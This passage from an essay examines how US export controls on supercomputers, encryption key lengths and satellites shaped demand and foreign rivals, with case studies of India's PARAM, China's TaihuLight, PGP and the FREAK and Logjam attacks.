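C-DAC's engineers had little experience, so they avoided designing a fast processor. They bought transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links to connect them, and divided each calculation among many of them. The PARAM 8000 of August 1991 had 256. At 4.25 megaflops each, their combined peak was 1,088 megaflops, which met C-DAC's target of 1,000. Patnaik reports that real programs ran at only 100 to 200 megaflops. In the next model, the PARAM 8600, C-DAC switched to an American processor, the Intel i860, and 16 of them ran real programs as fast as the 256 transputers had.

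In March 1993 the Washington Post reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy (reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*). The comparison apparently used theoretical peak speeds, because the Cray was faster in tests on weather programs. According to Outlook India, the PARAM 8600 took 55 minutes to analyse a day's weather, and the Cray took 25. *Modification of T21 Global Circulation Model for Implementation on Parallel-Processing System* (1993) found that a global weather model ran about eight times slower on 16 processors of C-DOT's machine than on one Cray processor.

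Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the weather program at C-DAC, told Martin and Raghuram that PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable. Bhasin had since joined Silicon Graphics, Cray's new owner. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program was written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway.

The PARAM 10000, which C-DAC unveiled in March 1998, was much faster, with a peak of 100 gigaflops (billion operations per second). It finished the same weather analysis in 3 minutes 40 seconds. It also used American processors, which Sun Microsystems had shipped in January, weeks before a tighter US limit took effect. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) questioned the excitement about the machine, since American computers were ten times faster and the design was not new.

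### Pride and purchases

Bhatkar spoke of the project in openly nationalist terms. He told Outlook India that "Great nations aren't built on borrowed technology" and called it "colonial, slavish" to assume that Western products were better. The names were also grand, with PARAM meaning "supreme" in Sanskrit and ANUPAM meaning "unparalleled". But Bhatkar made most of these statements some years after the refusal, when he was defending C-DAC's products against returning American competitors. In 1987, when the government wanted parliament to accept the smaller Cray, its minister had played down the difference.

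Government funding also had limits. Bhatkar said in 1998 that a machine ten times faster than the PARAM 10000 would cost at least two billion rupees, which C-DAC did not have. Countries that could buy American supercomputers freely were also building their own. Patnaik lists Europe and Japan alongside the United States in the race to build a one-teraflop machine. India might therefore have started a national programme even if it had not been refused supercomputers, though probably later or with less money.

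C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996. The foreign buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, which had reason to choose it on price, since a PARAM cost about $350,000 and a basic Cray $10 million. At home, several important users went back to American machines when they could. In 1996 even the Bhabha centre was planning to buy a Cray for work that its own computers could not do without modification. *Performance profiling and optimization of the NCMRWF's unified model (NCUM) vn13.0* (Gangwar, Routray and colleagues, 2026) lists the national forecasting centre's computers. The centre installed a PARAM in 1999, ten years after its first Cray, and bought Crays again in 2001, 2006 and 2018. These purchases suggest that pride was not the main motive.

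C-DAC is nevertheless still operating decades after the refusal. In 2015 India began a 45-billion-rupee National Supercomputing Mission, which aimed at self-reliance according to Rajya Sabha (2025). In January 2026 the engineering university IIT Madras opened a 3.1-petaflop (3,100-teraflop) PARAM that runs on C-DAC's own servers (IIT Madras, 2026). India could by then buy foreign machines, so fear of another refusal, industrial policy and pride are all more plausible motives than an actual shortage.

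### Did PARAM make Washington relent?

Cray's director of trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, complained in 1993 that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. But Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had worked, because India had been forced to develop its own computer and had ended up with one weaker than a Cray.

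American policy loosened soon afterwards. In 1994 the Indian Institute of Science, for which Cray had built its unsold machine, received an IBM supercomputer with the Commerce Department's approval. Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* gives its speed as 1.4 billion operations per second, which IBM had raised to 5.8 billion by June 1997. The timing alone does not show that PARAM caused the change in policy.

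The wider history suggests that American computer makers had stronger reasons than India's PARAM to want the export rules changed, though PARAM gave them a good example. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes the relaxations of 1993 and 1995 to lobbying by these companies, whose ordinary workstations had become fast enough to need licences. A Sun executive complained in 1993 about losing sales to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. The new rules applied to many countries that had built nothing like PARAM. In 1998 GAO found that American exporters could not name any sale lost to a foreign supplier in the group of countries that included India, China and Russia. US officials rated PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS, the unit used in the export limits, but India did not let them test it.

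### The Soviet Union had no chips to import

India's engineers could buy parts that Soviet engineers could not. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, describes how security policies on both sides cut Soviet computer designers off from Western components. The designers knew about Western developments but had to rely on Soviet chips. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western chips by then held over a million.

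Soviet designers tried to compensate for slow processors by connecting many of them, much as C-DAC did with better ones. They tried almost as many kinds of design as Western engineers did, but several of their fastest machines remained prototypes. Soviet mathematicians also developed methods that needed less computing power, which the Russian authors considered very successful for high-priority work. One of those authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16. The laboratory later went to some trouble to obtain American computers, so better mathematics had evidently not removed the need for faster machines.

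The Soviet case is strong evidence that refusing to sell a country computers does not reliably lead it to build an industry equal to the West's. Moscow had strong reasons to want fast computers, for weapons and for prestige, and decades to build them. The case is weaker evidence about how much damage the Western controls did. Goodman and colleagues blame cumbersome political and economic institutions as well as poor chips, and those institutions would have held the industry back under free trade too. After the Soviet collapse, Russian organisations often could not afford workstations even when they could legally buy them. GAO reported in 1998 that Russia was between three and ten years behind the West.

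American officials had withheld a finished supercomputer, but India could easily buy transputers and ordinary microprocessors, which were on open sale and were a good substitute for the machine's main components. This let India avoid the hardest part of the problem. The transputer's makers had produced more than a million of them, and hundreds of such chips could fit in a suitcase.

### China's ranking and the Intel refusal

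National prestige in supercomputing is unusually easy to observe because specialists have ranked the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year since 1993. Their Top500 list uses the Linpack benchmark, in which a computer solves n linear equations with n unknowns. The computer's score is the number of operations, counted as about (2/3)n³ + 2n², divided by the time taken. A country that tops the list gets headlines even if its computer performs poorly on other tasks.

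China's Tianhe-2 led the TOP500 list of supercomputers from June 2013. It used Intel processors throughout and had a peak of 54.9 petaflops. Its operators planned to double that to about 110 petaflops in 2015 with more Intel parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

The Commerce Department stopped this upgrade. According to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), Intel said officials had told it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and was turned down. In February 2015 the department put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2, and the supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin. The official notice linked Tianhe-2 and an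 earlier machine to "nuclear explosive activities", according to the Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*. The press reported the news in April.

This refusal came with a danger label, but Tianhe-2's speed was already public, so the only new information in the label was that officials were concerned about the machine's military use.

### Sunway TaihuLight

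In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors, each with 260 cores. SC16 (2016), the blog of an American supercomputing conference, described it as nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and three times as efficient. Guangwen Yang, director of the Wuxi centre that housed it, took pride in the "homegrown processors", according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* (2016).

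Most of the work on TaihuLight must have come before the ban, although the machine looked like a reply to it. TaihuLight debuted only 16 months after the Entity List notice, which is very little time to design a new processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and get the machine running. Its builders had already made a computer, Sunway BlueLight, from their own 16-core processors in 2011. Neither they nor the Wuxi centre were among the four institutions listed in 2015, and they had been following a different plan from those institutions.

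The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. After losing access to Intel's parts, the defence university replaced the machine's Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the arithmetic, with Chinese ones called Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine appeared on the list in June 2018 at 61 petaflops, about three years later than originally planned. It still used Intel's main processors.

The refusal probably affected budgets too. Dongarra (2016), one of the editors of the Top500, told American officials that China had put more emphasis on its own hardware and software since the Commerce Department's action. Dongarra summarized the attitude as "anything but from the US" and said China planned to use no American chips in its next generation of machines. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* had reported in 2015 that China was already developing its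 own processors, so the refusal strengthened an existing policy. One of the three Chinese projects Dongarra described was still considering chips from AMD, another American company.

TaihuLight's design suited the ranking better than it suited many scientific programs. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, a good result at 74% of its theoretical peak of 125. Rupp (2016) calculated that each quarter of a processor could perform 765 billion operations per second but fetch only 34 billion bytes from memory. A standard scientific number takes up 8 bytes, so that is 34/8 = 4.25 billion numbers. To run at full speed, the processor therefore has to perform 765/4.25 = 180 operations for each number it fetches. Linpack can come close to this because it uses each number many times, but many simulations cannot. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory, Tianhe-2 was still faster, at 0.58 petaflops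 against TaihuLight's 0.37.

Perhaps the designers wanted first place and economised on everything else. They may equally have used slow memory because they could get it at a reasonable price. A Chinese team did use the machine for serious work, winning the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in the field, for an atmospheric simulation that ran on most of its cores.

### Leaving the rankings

American officials later added organizations involved in China's domestic supercomputers to the Entity List. In June 2019 they listed the computer maker Sugon, three of its affiliates and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology (Winston & Strawn, *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*). In April 2021 they added seven more, including the Wuxi centre, the Shanghai centre that had designed TaihuLight's processor, and the chip company Phytium (Thompson Hine,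 *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021).

Chinese institutions had meanwhile stopped entering their best computers in the Top500. When the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to exceed an exaflop (a thousand petaflops) in 2022, specialists believed China already had two computers of that class, neither of which was on the list. If Chinese leaders had built these machines mainly for prestige, they gave up an easy chance to claim a world first.

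The usual explanation is that publicity had become dangerous, because a high ranking could draw American attention to a machine's suppliers, and Chinese designers still depended on foreign companies for some manufacturing and software. Some work was still made public. A team using a new Sunway computer published its results and won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2021. In this case, official attention seems to have made builders less willing to advertise their machines, though they kept building them.

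## Key-length limits on encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption makes a message unreadable without a secret number called a key. For most of the 1990s the United States let companies export encryption freely only if its keys were short, and until the end of 1996 it classed most other encryption as munitions. Few buyers of encryption can tell a good product from a bad one, whereas a weather centre can time its own program on a computer before buying it. An official line between strong and weak encryption should therefore have influenced buyers more than the MTOPS limit influenced computer buyers. It apparently did, mostly by damaging the reputation of the products that the government allowed companies to export.

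### What a key length measures

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2ᵏ possible keys of k bits. Someone who intercepts a message can run a brute-force search, trying every key until one produces readable text. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work of searching them.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, gives a useful speed for comparison. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested about 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 graphics computer. At that speed a complete search would take:

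| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every possible key by 65,536, which a government or a large group of volunteers could overcome with more and better machines. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work by almost 5 × 10²¹, which no conceivable number of machines could make up for.

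A programmer can lengthen an encryption key by choosing a different cipher or changing a setting, and the program runs at much the same speed. Making a faster computer requires better chips. Exceeding the MTOPS limit on computers might therefore have been evidence of engineering skill, but exceeding the key-length limit was not.

### From the munitions list to the shop shelf

At the start of the 1990s, the State Department controlled exports of most encryption under the US Munitions List, which covers items the department considers inherently military. Exporters needed the department's specific approval. It could take as long as it liked to decide, did not have to consider whether foreign sellers offered the same thing, and did not have to defend its decision in court. Americans could buy and use encryption of any strength within the United States.

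In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used 40-bit keys with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the limit was most likely a political compromise.

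Outsiders nevertheless treated the key-length limit as a technical judgement. Many argued that any encryption approved for export must be weak, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government, would never approve an export it could not easily defeat. The committee pointed out that this reasoning would discredit any limit the government could ever agree to.

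President Clinton ordered most commercial encryption off the munitions list in November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the new terms. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or promote key recovery, a design that lets officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's help or knowledge. The bureau would check their progress every six months. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

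The President also declared that encryption exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about foreign availability were too secret to debate in public. Encryption companies could still cite foreign availability, as computer makers had done with some success, but officials no longer had to respond to the argument.

The conditions then fell away within about two years.

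| Rule issued | What companies could export without individual licences |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, with a key recovery plan |
| September 1998 | Any key length to banks and financial institutions in 45 countries |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without a plan; any length to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in listed countries, to insurers, health organisations and online shops |
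| January 2000 | Any length to any non-government buyer; "retail" products to governments too |

Most of these exports still needed a one-time technical review, and none could go to the seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Officials classified products as retail based on their functions, sales volume and distribution, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). A retail product's popularity had thus become a reason to allow its export. In October 2000 the government also dropped the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

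### Breaking keys in public

Amateurs did much to settle public opinion of 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, took up a challenge to decrypt an order form sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode. He found the key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and said that many people had access to that much computing power. The MIT student also took eight days, but used only one machine.

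RSA Data Security then offered cash prizes for breaking the keys. The company sold encryption and opposed the export limits, so it stood to benefit if the keys were broken quickly and with press coverage.

| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers | Under 5 months from the contest's start |
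| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine, with about 100,000 computers over the internet | Just over 22 hours |

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data. The June 1997 result came six months after the government began letting companies export 56-bit products on condition that they made a promise about key recovery. By the time the government removed that condition at the end of 1998, a civil liberties group with $250,000 could break a 56-bit key in a weekend.

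The contests also showed how steeply the work of breaking a key increases with its length. Volunteers broke a 56-bit RC5 key in 250 days in 1997. The 64-bit contest, with 256 times as many keys, lasted until July 2002, even though computers had become much faster and more people took part.

These demonstrations make it harder to tell how the official limit affected demand. After 1995, a bank that refused 40-bit software had good evidence that strangers could read its messages, and would have wanted longer keys even if no government had ever mentioned key length. The limit itself kept products at 40 bits when makers could have lengthened the keys at almost no cost, and it gave those products a collective name, "export grade".

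### Two editions of one browser

Netscape made its browser in two editions. The American edition could use 128-bit keys, while the international edition was limited to 40-bit keys for traffic and 512-bit public keys for agreeing on a traffic key. Public keys of this kind must be much longer to provide the same security because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every possible key. Apart from being on opposite sides of the export threshold, the editions were nearly the same, and Americans were free to choose either.

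Most American users of Netscape's browser had the weak edition because it was easier to get. The National Research Council explains that in early 1996 Netscape sold the strong, 128-bit edition in boxes and gave away the weak one over the internet, where foreigners could download it too. Netscape later let Americans download the strong edition, but this took more steps, and many still didn't bother.

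This is better evidence than the Power Mac sales figures because the buyers had a real choice and the supply was unlimited. Most home users did not go to a shop or fill in a form to get the strong edition, even though it was both officially restricted and more secure. Any effect the label had on them must have been small, though it could have been larger if Netscape had advertised the restriction as Apple did.

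Companies were more demanding. The council's committee reported that corporate buyers treated the strength sold in America as normal and saw exportable versions as defective. Under the theory of certification, a restricted product gains prestige if buyers see it as something extra compared with an unrestricted baseline. These buyers instead took the restricted, full-strength product as their baseline, so the limit hurt the reputation of the export editions more than it helped that of the domestic ones. American vendors, who made about half their sales abroad, had to sell the editions with the bad reputation.

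Many vendors responded by weakening the encryption they sold at home as well as abroad. Writing a second version was cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it were not, so some shipped one exportable product worldwide. Microsoft sold Windows NT 4 everywhere with 40-bit encryption as the default, and left American customers to replace it if they wanted stronger encryption. One company told the committee that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including functions the rules exempted, because it expected export problems. These companies behaved as if the label were a regulatory cost to avoid, rather than something that would help sell software.

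Lotus, which made the office program Notes, tried a compromise in 1996. Its international edition used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form the NSA could read. The NSA had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64. The arrangement caused an uproar in 1997 when Swedish newspaper readers learned that their parliament and tax authority used the program. Foreign customers could evidently object to weak American encryption, and also to stronger encryption that gave the NSA an advantage in breaking it.

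### The price of 128 bits

"128-bit" became a selling point. Banks told customers which browser to install, and online shops displayed the number next to a picture of a padlock. Few of these customers could have said what the number measured, but they had learned that 128 was good and 40 was bad. American export rules had made those the two key lengths on offer.

The market for server certificates, electronic documents that prove a website's identity to a browser, provides one of the few prices for the difference between export-grade and strong encryption. From 1997 the US government let companies such as VeriSign sell a special kind, at first only to banks. The export-grade browsers used by foreign customers already contained 128-bit encryption, but they normally connected at 40 bits and switched to 128 only when they recognised a certificate permitting it.

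In the early 2000s VeriSign charged about $895 a year for a certificate with this feature and about $349 for an ordinary one. The extra $546 bought more than a label, because the expensive certificate came with a larger warranty and gave much better protection to visitors with old export browsers. Those browsers stayed in use for years after January 2000, when companies became free to ship 128-bit versions nearly everywhere.

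But sellers went on offering the feature into the 2010s, when hardly anyone still had a browser that needed it. A modern browser would use strong encryption with the cheaper certificate too, because the browser and server negotiate the key length. By then, a shop that paid extra for "128-bit" security got little more than the label, the warranty and perhaps some reassurance. The export limit had created a marketing category that outlived it. Sellers advertised strength and safety, though, and customers paid to protect their credit cards. Very few of them can have known that the US government had once thought 128-bit encryption dangerous.

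The Commerce Department thought that the more alarming label, "munitions", hurt sales. In *Encryption*, a chapter of its report to Congress on the export controls in force in 1998, it argued that taking products off the munitions list might make them easier to sell to foreign civilian buyers, who "prefer not to trade in items the United States considers to be munitions". The department was defending its own reform and gave no sales figures, but nothing in the corporate evidence contradicts its claim.

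### Phil Zimmermann and the munitions T-shirt

The word "munition" appealed more to people who enjoyed provoking the government. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Friends put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. From 1993 federal prosecutors and customs investigators looked into whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

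In a 2001 note for PGP's tenth anniversary, Zimmermann wrote that the investigation had helped to make the program popular and to start the controversy that ended the export limits. In his biography, he says that PGP became the world's most widely used email encryption software despite government persecution and without a company or paid staff behind it. Supporters of PGP have often repeated the first account, which is plausible because newspapers had little reason to write about a free email utility until its author faced prison.

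The investigation can explain only part of PGP's popularity. In the same anniversary note, Zimmermann recalled that interest surged right after the 1991 release and that volunteers around the world offered to adapt the program to other computers. In September 1992, before the investigation became public, they produced a much improved second version in about ten languages. PGP was also free and good, and it had few rivals for several years. Because anyone could copy it, nobody counted its users month by month, so there are no figures to show whether use jumped in 1993.

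Any jump in demand for PGP would be hard to attribute to the official label, because a prosecution also brings publicity and a sympathetic defendant. Many other American programs were classed as munitions under the same rules and did not become famous. This suggests that the drama around Zimmermann did more for PGP than its legal category did, much as the famous banned books gained readers while hundreds of other banned titles did not.

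Activists also turned the designation into a joke. In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back reduced the RSA public-key cipher to a few lines of the programming language Perl, short enough to print on clothing. A T-shirt with the code carried a warning that it was a munition and that the wearer must not export it or show it to foreigners. At least one man had the code tattooed on his arm. The label was clearly a prestige signal for these people, but they valued it because they thought the rule absurd, not because it had convinced them that the product was formidable.

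Under the December 1996 rule, a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to export control, but the same text on a disk was. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of version 5.0, carried the books to Europe and scanned more than 6,000 pages back into a computer. The work they put into getting around the restriction suggests that people abroad wanted the program itself, not just the story around it. Network Associates, an American security company, bought Zimmermann's commercial company in December 1997 for about $36 million.

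### Selling against the American limit

Foreign companies used the American export rules to market their own products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) collects advertisements telling customers that American encryption was weak or came with red tape. JCP, a British company, called the exportable American tools "crippled" and mentioned that amateurs had broken a key in 56 hours, evidently the 1998 contest result. Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors. Data Fellows in Finland pointed out that customers could use its products in any country where encryption was legal, including the United States, which did not restrict imports.

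The American rule raised demand for the products in these advertisements, which it did not cover. The companies were selling freedom from American control, as European satellite makers later did. The limit kept most of their customers from buying the strong American version, so this is mainly a denial effect, though the official classification of 40-bit keys as harmless also contributed.

Some products existed only because of the limit. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program called WebSecure that sent the traffic of a 40-bit export browser through its own 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, did something similar for banks. In 1998 a committee that advised the US President, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, reported that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Brokat had entered the market by offering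 German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, because the company had used it to win customers for a whole banking system.

In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned the Central Vigilance Commission, a public watchdog, that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on. The commission replied that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy Indian security software. After the long argument over the Cray computers, Indian officials readily believed that the United States was keeping the better product for itself.

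Foreign encryption products often fell short of their advertising. According to a Commerce Department press release in *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market*, a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the NSA tested 28 foreign programs for a 1995 study and found some less secure than their makers claimed. The NSA had an interest in that finding, but the National Research Council's committee found evidence of similar defects in the makers' own manuals. One British product used 56-bit DES but built the key from a password, ignored the difference between capital and small letters, and advised customers to use at least six letters or digits. A six-character password allowed 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible keys, about 1/500 as many as the 40-bit American software.

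The joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded that customers sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that only looked weaker, because they could not measure the real strength. As in the Bayes example, they relied on a public mark, in this case key length, which anyone could print on a box. Key length accurately indicated a product's resistance to one kind of attack, but not to others.

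### Counting foreign products

Opponents claimed that the limits were creating a foreign encryption industry, and the survey by Hoffman and colleagues became their best-known evidence. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in May 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

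The researchers started from an existing database and found the 149 extra products in three weeks by posting requests on mailing lists and newsgroups, reading trade magazines and searching the web. This method can reliably show that a product exists, but it is a poor way to measure growth. Five of Mexico's six products, for instance, were added because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996. Some of the apparent growth may reflect better searching, which had become much easier as companies put their catalogues online. The researchers also spent less effort on updating old entries than on finding new ones, which makes a rising total more likely.

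Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the limits, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. These ties are a reason to treat the survey's interpretation with care, though anyone could check its list of products.

The larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison with growth in the absence of export controls. Hoffman and colleagues did not update the 1997 count of 963 American products, but they expected that it had grown too. The internet was spreading, companies had begun to sell things online, and engineers had just published new standards for secure networks. All of these would have increased the number of encryption products in Germany or Japan even without American controls. The researchers acknowledged this and left it to future research to separate the effect of regulation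 from that of internet growth.

Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, this time because officials in several countries wanted to require back doors.

| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the US | 35 | 54 |
| US products | Not updated (963 in 1997) | 304 |
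| Leading foreign country | Britain, 139 | Germany, 112 |
| Main method | Existing database, calls for information, web searches | Blog and newsletter appeals, app stores, web searches |

The two surveys don't reliably show whether the limits helped or hurt the foreign industry. The foreign count was about a third lower after 16 years of almost free American exports, which could mean that the limits had helped foreign companies. But the foreign share of the total rose from 41% in 1997 to 63% in 2016, which would suggest that those companies did better without the limits. Both surveys were incomplete and gave their totals as minimums, and very few products appeared in both. Schneier and colleagues found it easy to add entries up to the last minute.

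Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. That claim is stronger than the survey supports. The survey showed that a determined buyer could find a foreign product, but not how many more products the buyer would have found without the limits, or how much easier they would have been to use.

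A better test would compare the products that the limits covered with those they exempted. From 1990 the munitions list still controlled products that kept messages secret, but no longer covered those that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. If the limits caused the foreign growth, foreign companies should have gained ground faster in secrecy products than in exempt ones. The old database recorded what each product did, so someone could have made this comparison, at least roughly. Until someone does, WebSecure and Brokat are better evidence of cause than the total of 805, because their customers were buying a remedy for the American limit. They show that the rule helped some rivals, but not how many.

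### The case that the limits worked

The National Research Council's committee says that American officials aimed to delay the spread of encryption rather than stop it permanently, and that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run. The existence of 805 foreign products is therefore a weak objection to the export limits. A spy agency that reads millions of messages loses little if a few specialists can buy a strong cipher, but a great deal if every copy of Windows encrypts by default.

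The committee concluded that the limits had appreciably slowed the use of encryption. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies sold encryption as part of a word processor or an operating system. The 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Separate security programs were less convenient, so fewer people used them. Although foreign vendors sold many encryption products, they therefore had not made up for the limits on American ones.

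In its 1998 chapter, the Commerce Department likewise argued that critics exaggerated how widely encryption was available abroad and that American companies still dominated the market. It received 1,753 applications for encryption licences in the 1998 financial year, approved 1,575 and denied 13. The small number of denials understates the burden, because officials returned the other 165 applications, worth about $378 million, without a decision. Companies also negotiated with the NSA before they applied, and some foreign customers never approached an American supplier because they expected a long wait.

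The size of the delay is unknown. The committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any kind, so indifference explains part of the low use abroad. The United States is a poor comparison, however, because the limits had also weakened the software sold there. Estimates of the affected market ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, depending on whether one counted only security products or every program that might contain encryption. The committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100, so industry figures for "lost sales" deserve caution.

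The committee recommended a middle course. Tech Monitor reported at the time that it wanted 56-bit DES to be easy to export and the threshold to rise periodically as technology advanced. It also warned that foreign competitors could step in where American vendors could not meet demand. The committee thus accepted both that the limits were slowing the spread of encryption and that they would eventually help rivals. These effects can coexist for years, because a new foreign company cannot quickly replace the software that most of the world's computers already run.

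### What the weak versions left behind

The export limits also did damage that did not show up in 1999 sales figures. Programmers had built the weak options into the standard rules that browsers and servers use to agree on encryption, so that an American server could communicate with an export browser. These options were little needed after January 2000, but many companies kept them because removing them might break something and they seemed harmless as long as browsers requested strong encryption.

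In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website could tamper with the start of the connection and make both sides accept an export-grade 512-bit public key. The user's browser had requested strong encryption and gave no warning. Breaking a 512-bit key took a research team about 300 computers and several months in 1999, but by 2015 anyone could do it in hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website, were initially vulnerable.

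A second group, which included several of the same researchers, published the Logjam attack two months later. It exploited the export-grade setting of Diffie-Hellman, a different method for agreeing on keys. Many servers used the same large number for this method, so an attacker could do most of the computation once, in about a week, and then break individual connections in a minute or two. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

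Software companies fixed the browsers and servers within weeks of each announcement. Programming errors were partly to blame, since some browsers accepted weak keys they had never requested. So were operators who had not switched off an obsolete option. That option existed only because of the export limits. The US government had intended the 40-bit and 512-bit versions for foreigners, but they were still exposing Americans to attack fifteen years after it gave up the policy.

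## Satellites and dangerous pathogens

Congress put satellites back on the munitions list while the US government was taking encryption off it. American companies' share of the world satellite market then fell, and European manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts. Research on anthrax and Ebola, by contrast, grew after the government tightened its rules for dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. Researchers have measured both changes, but it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of a telecommunications slump in the satellite case and a bioterrorist attack in the pathogen case.

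### How satellites became munitions again

The State Department controls exports of items on the munitions list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules covered commercial communications satellites until 1996, when the government moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In February of that year, a Chinese Long March rocket had crashed while carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, discussed the accident with Chinese engineers, and the Defense Department later concluded that these discussions had very likely led China to the true cause of the crash. Satellite launchers have much in common with missiles, so Congress saw the discussions as a leak of military technology. In 1998 it passed a law that returned satellites and all related parts to the munitions list on 15 March 1999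 and took away the president's power to remove them.

The satellites did not change that month and had not passed a performance threshold, so their capability cannot explain any change in demand. Congress acted because of what engineers had told China, and buyers learned nothing from the designation about how good the satellites were.

Buyers did notice the paperwork. The fullest account is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which draws on a Commerce Department survey of 202 American space companies. Before a company could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, it needed State Department approval of a "technical assistance agreement". The average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. One large contractor reported that it also had to give 45 days' notice of overseas meetings so that the Defense Department could send monitors,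 which could add more than $300,000 to a programme's cost. If Congress had to be notified of a sale, the whole process took about six months.

The State Department refused only 0.8% to 1.4% of the surveyed companies' licence applications each year from 2003 to 2006, and at most about a third of one percent of those for allied countries. Most customers therefore faced delay and uncertainty rather than refusal. The burden fell hardest on small suppliers, whose compliance costs came to nearly 8% of their foreign sales, compared with about 1% for the largest contractors. About 16% of companies had decided not to apply for licences in future.

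### How much of the market American companies lost

Everyone who measured the American share of the satellite market found that it fell after 1999, but their estimates of the fall differ. The Air Force study gives a smaller fall than either the online magazine The Space Review or *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a statement from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that opposed the controls.

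| What the share measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
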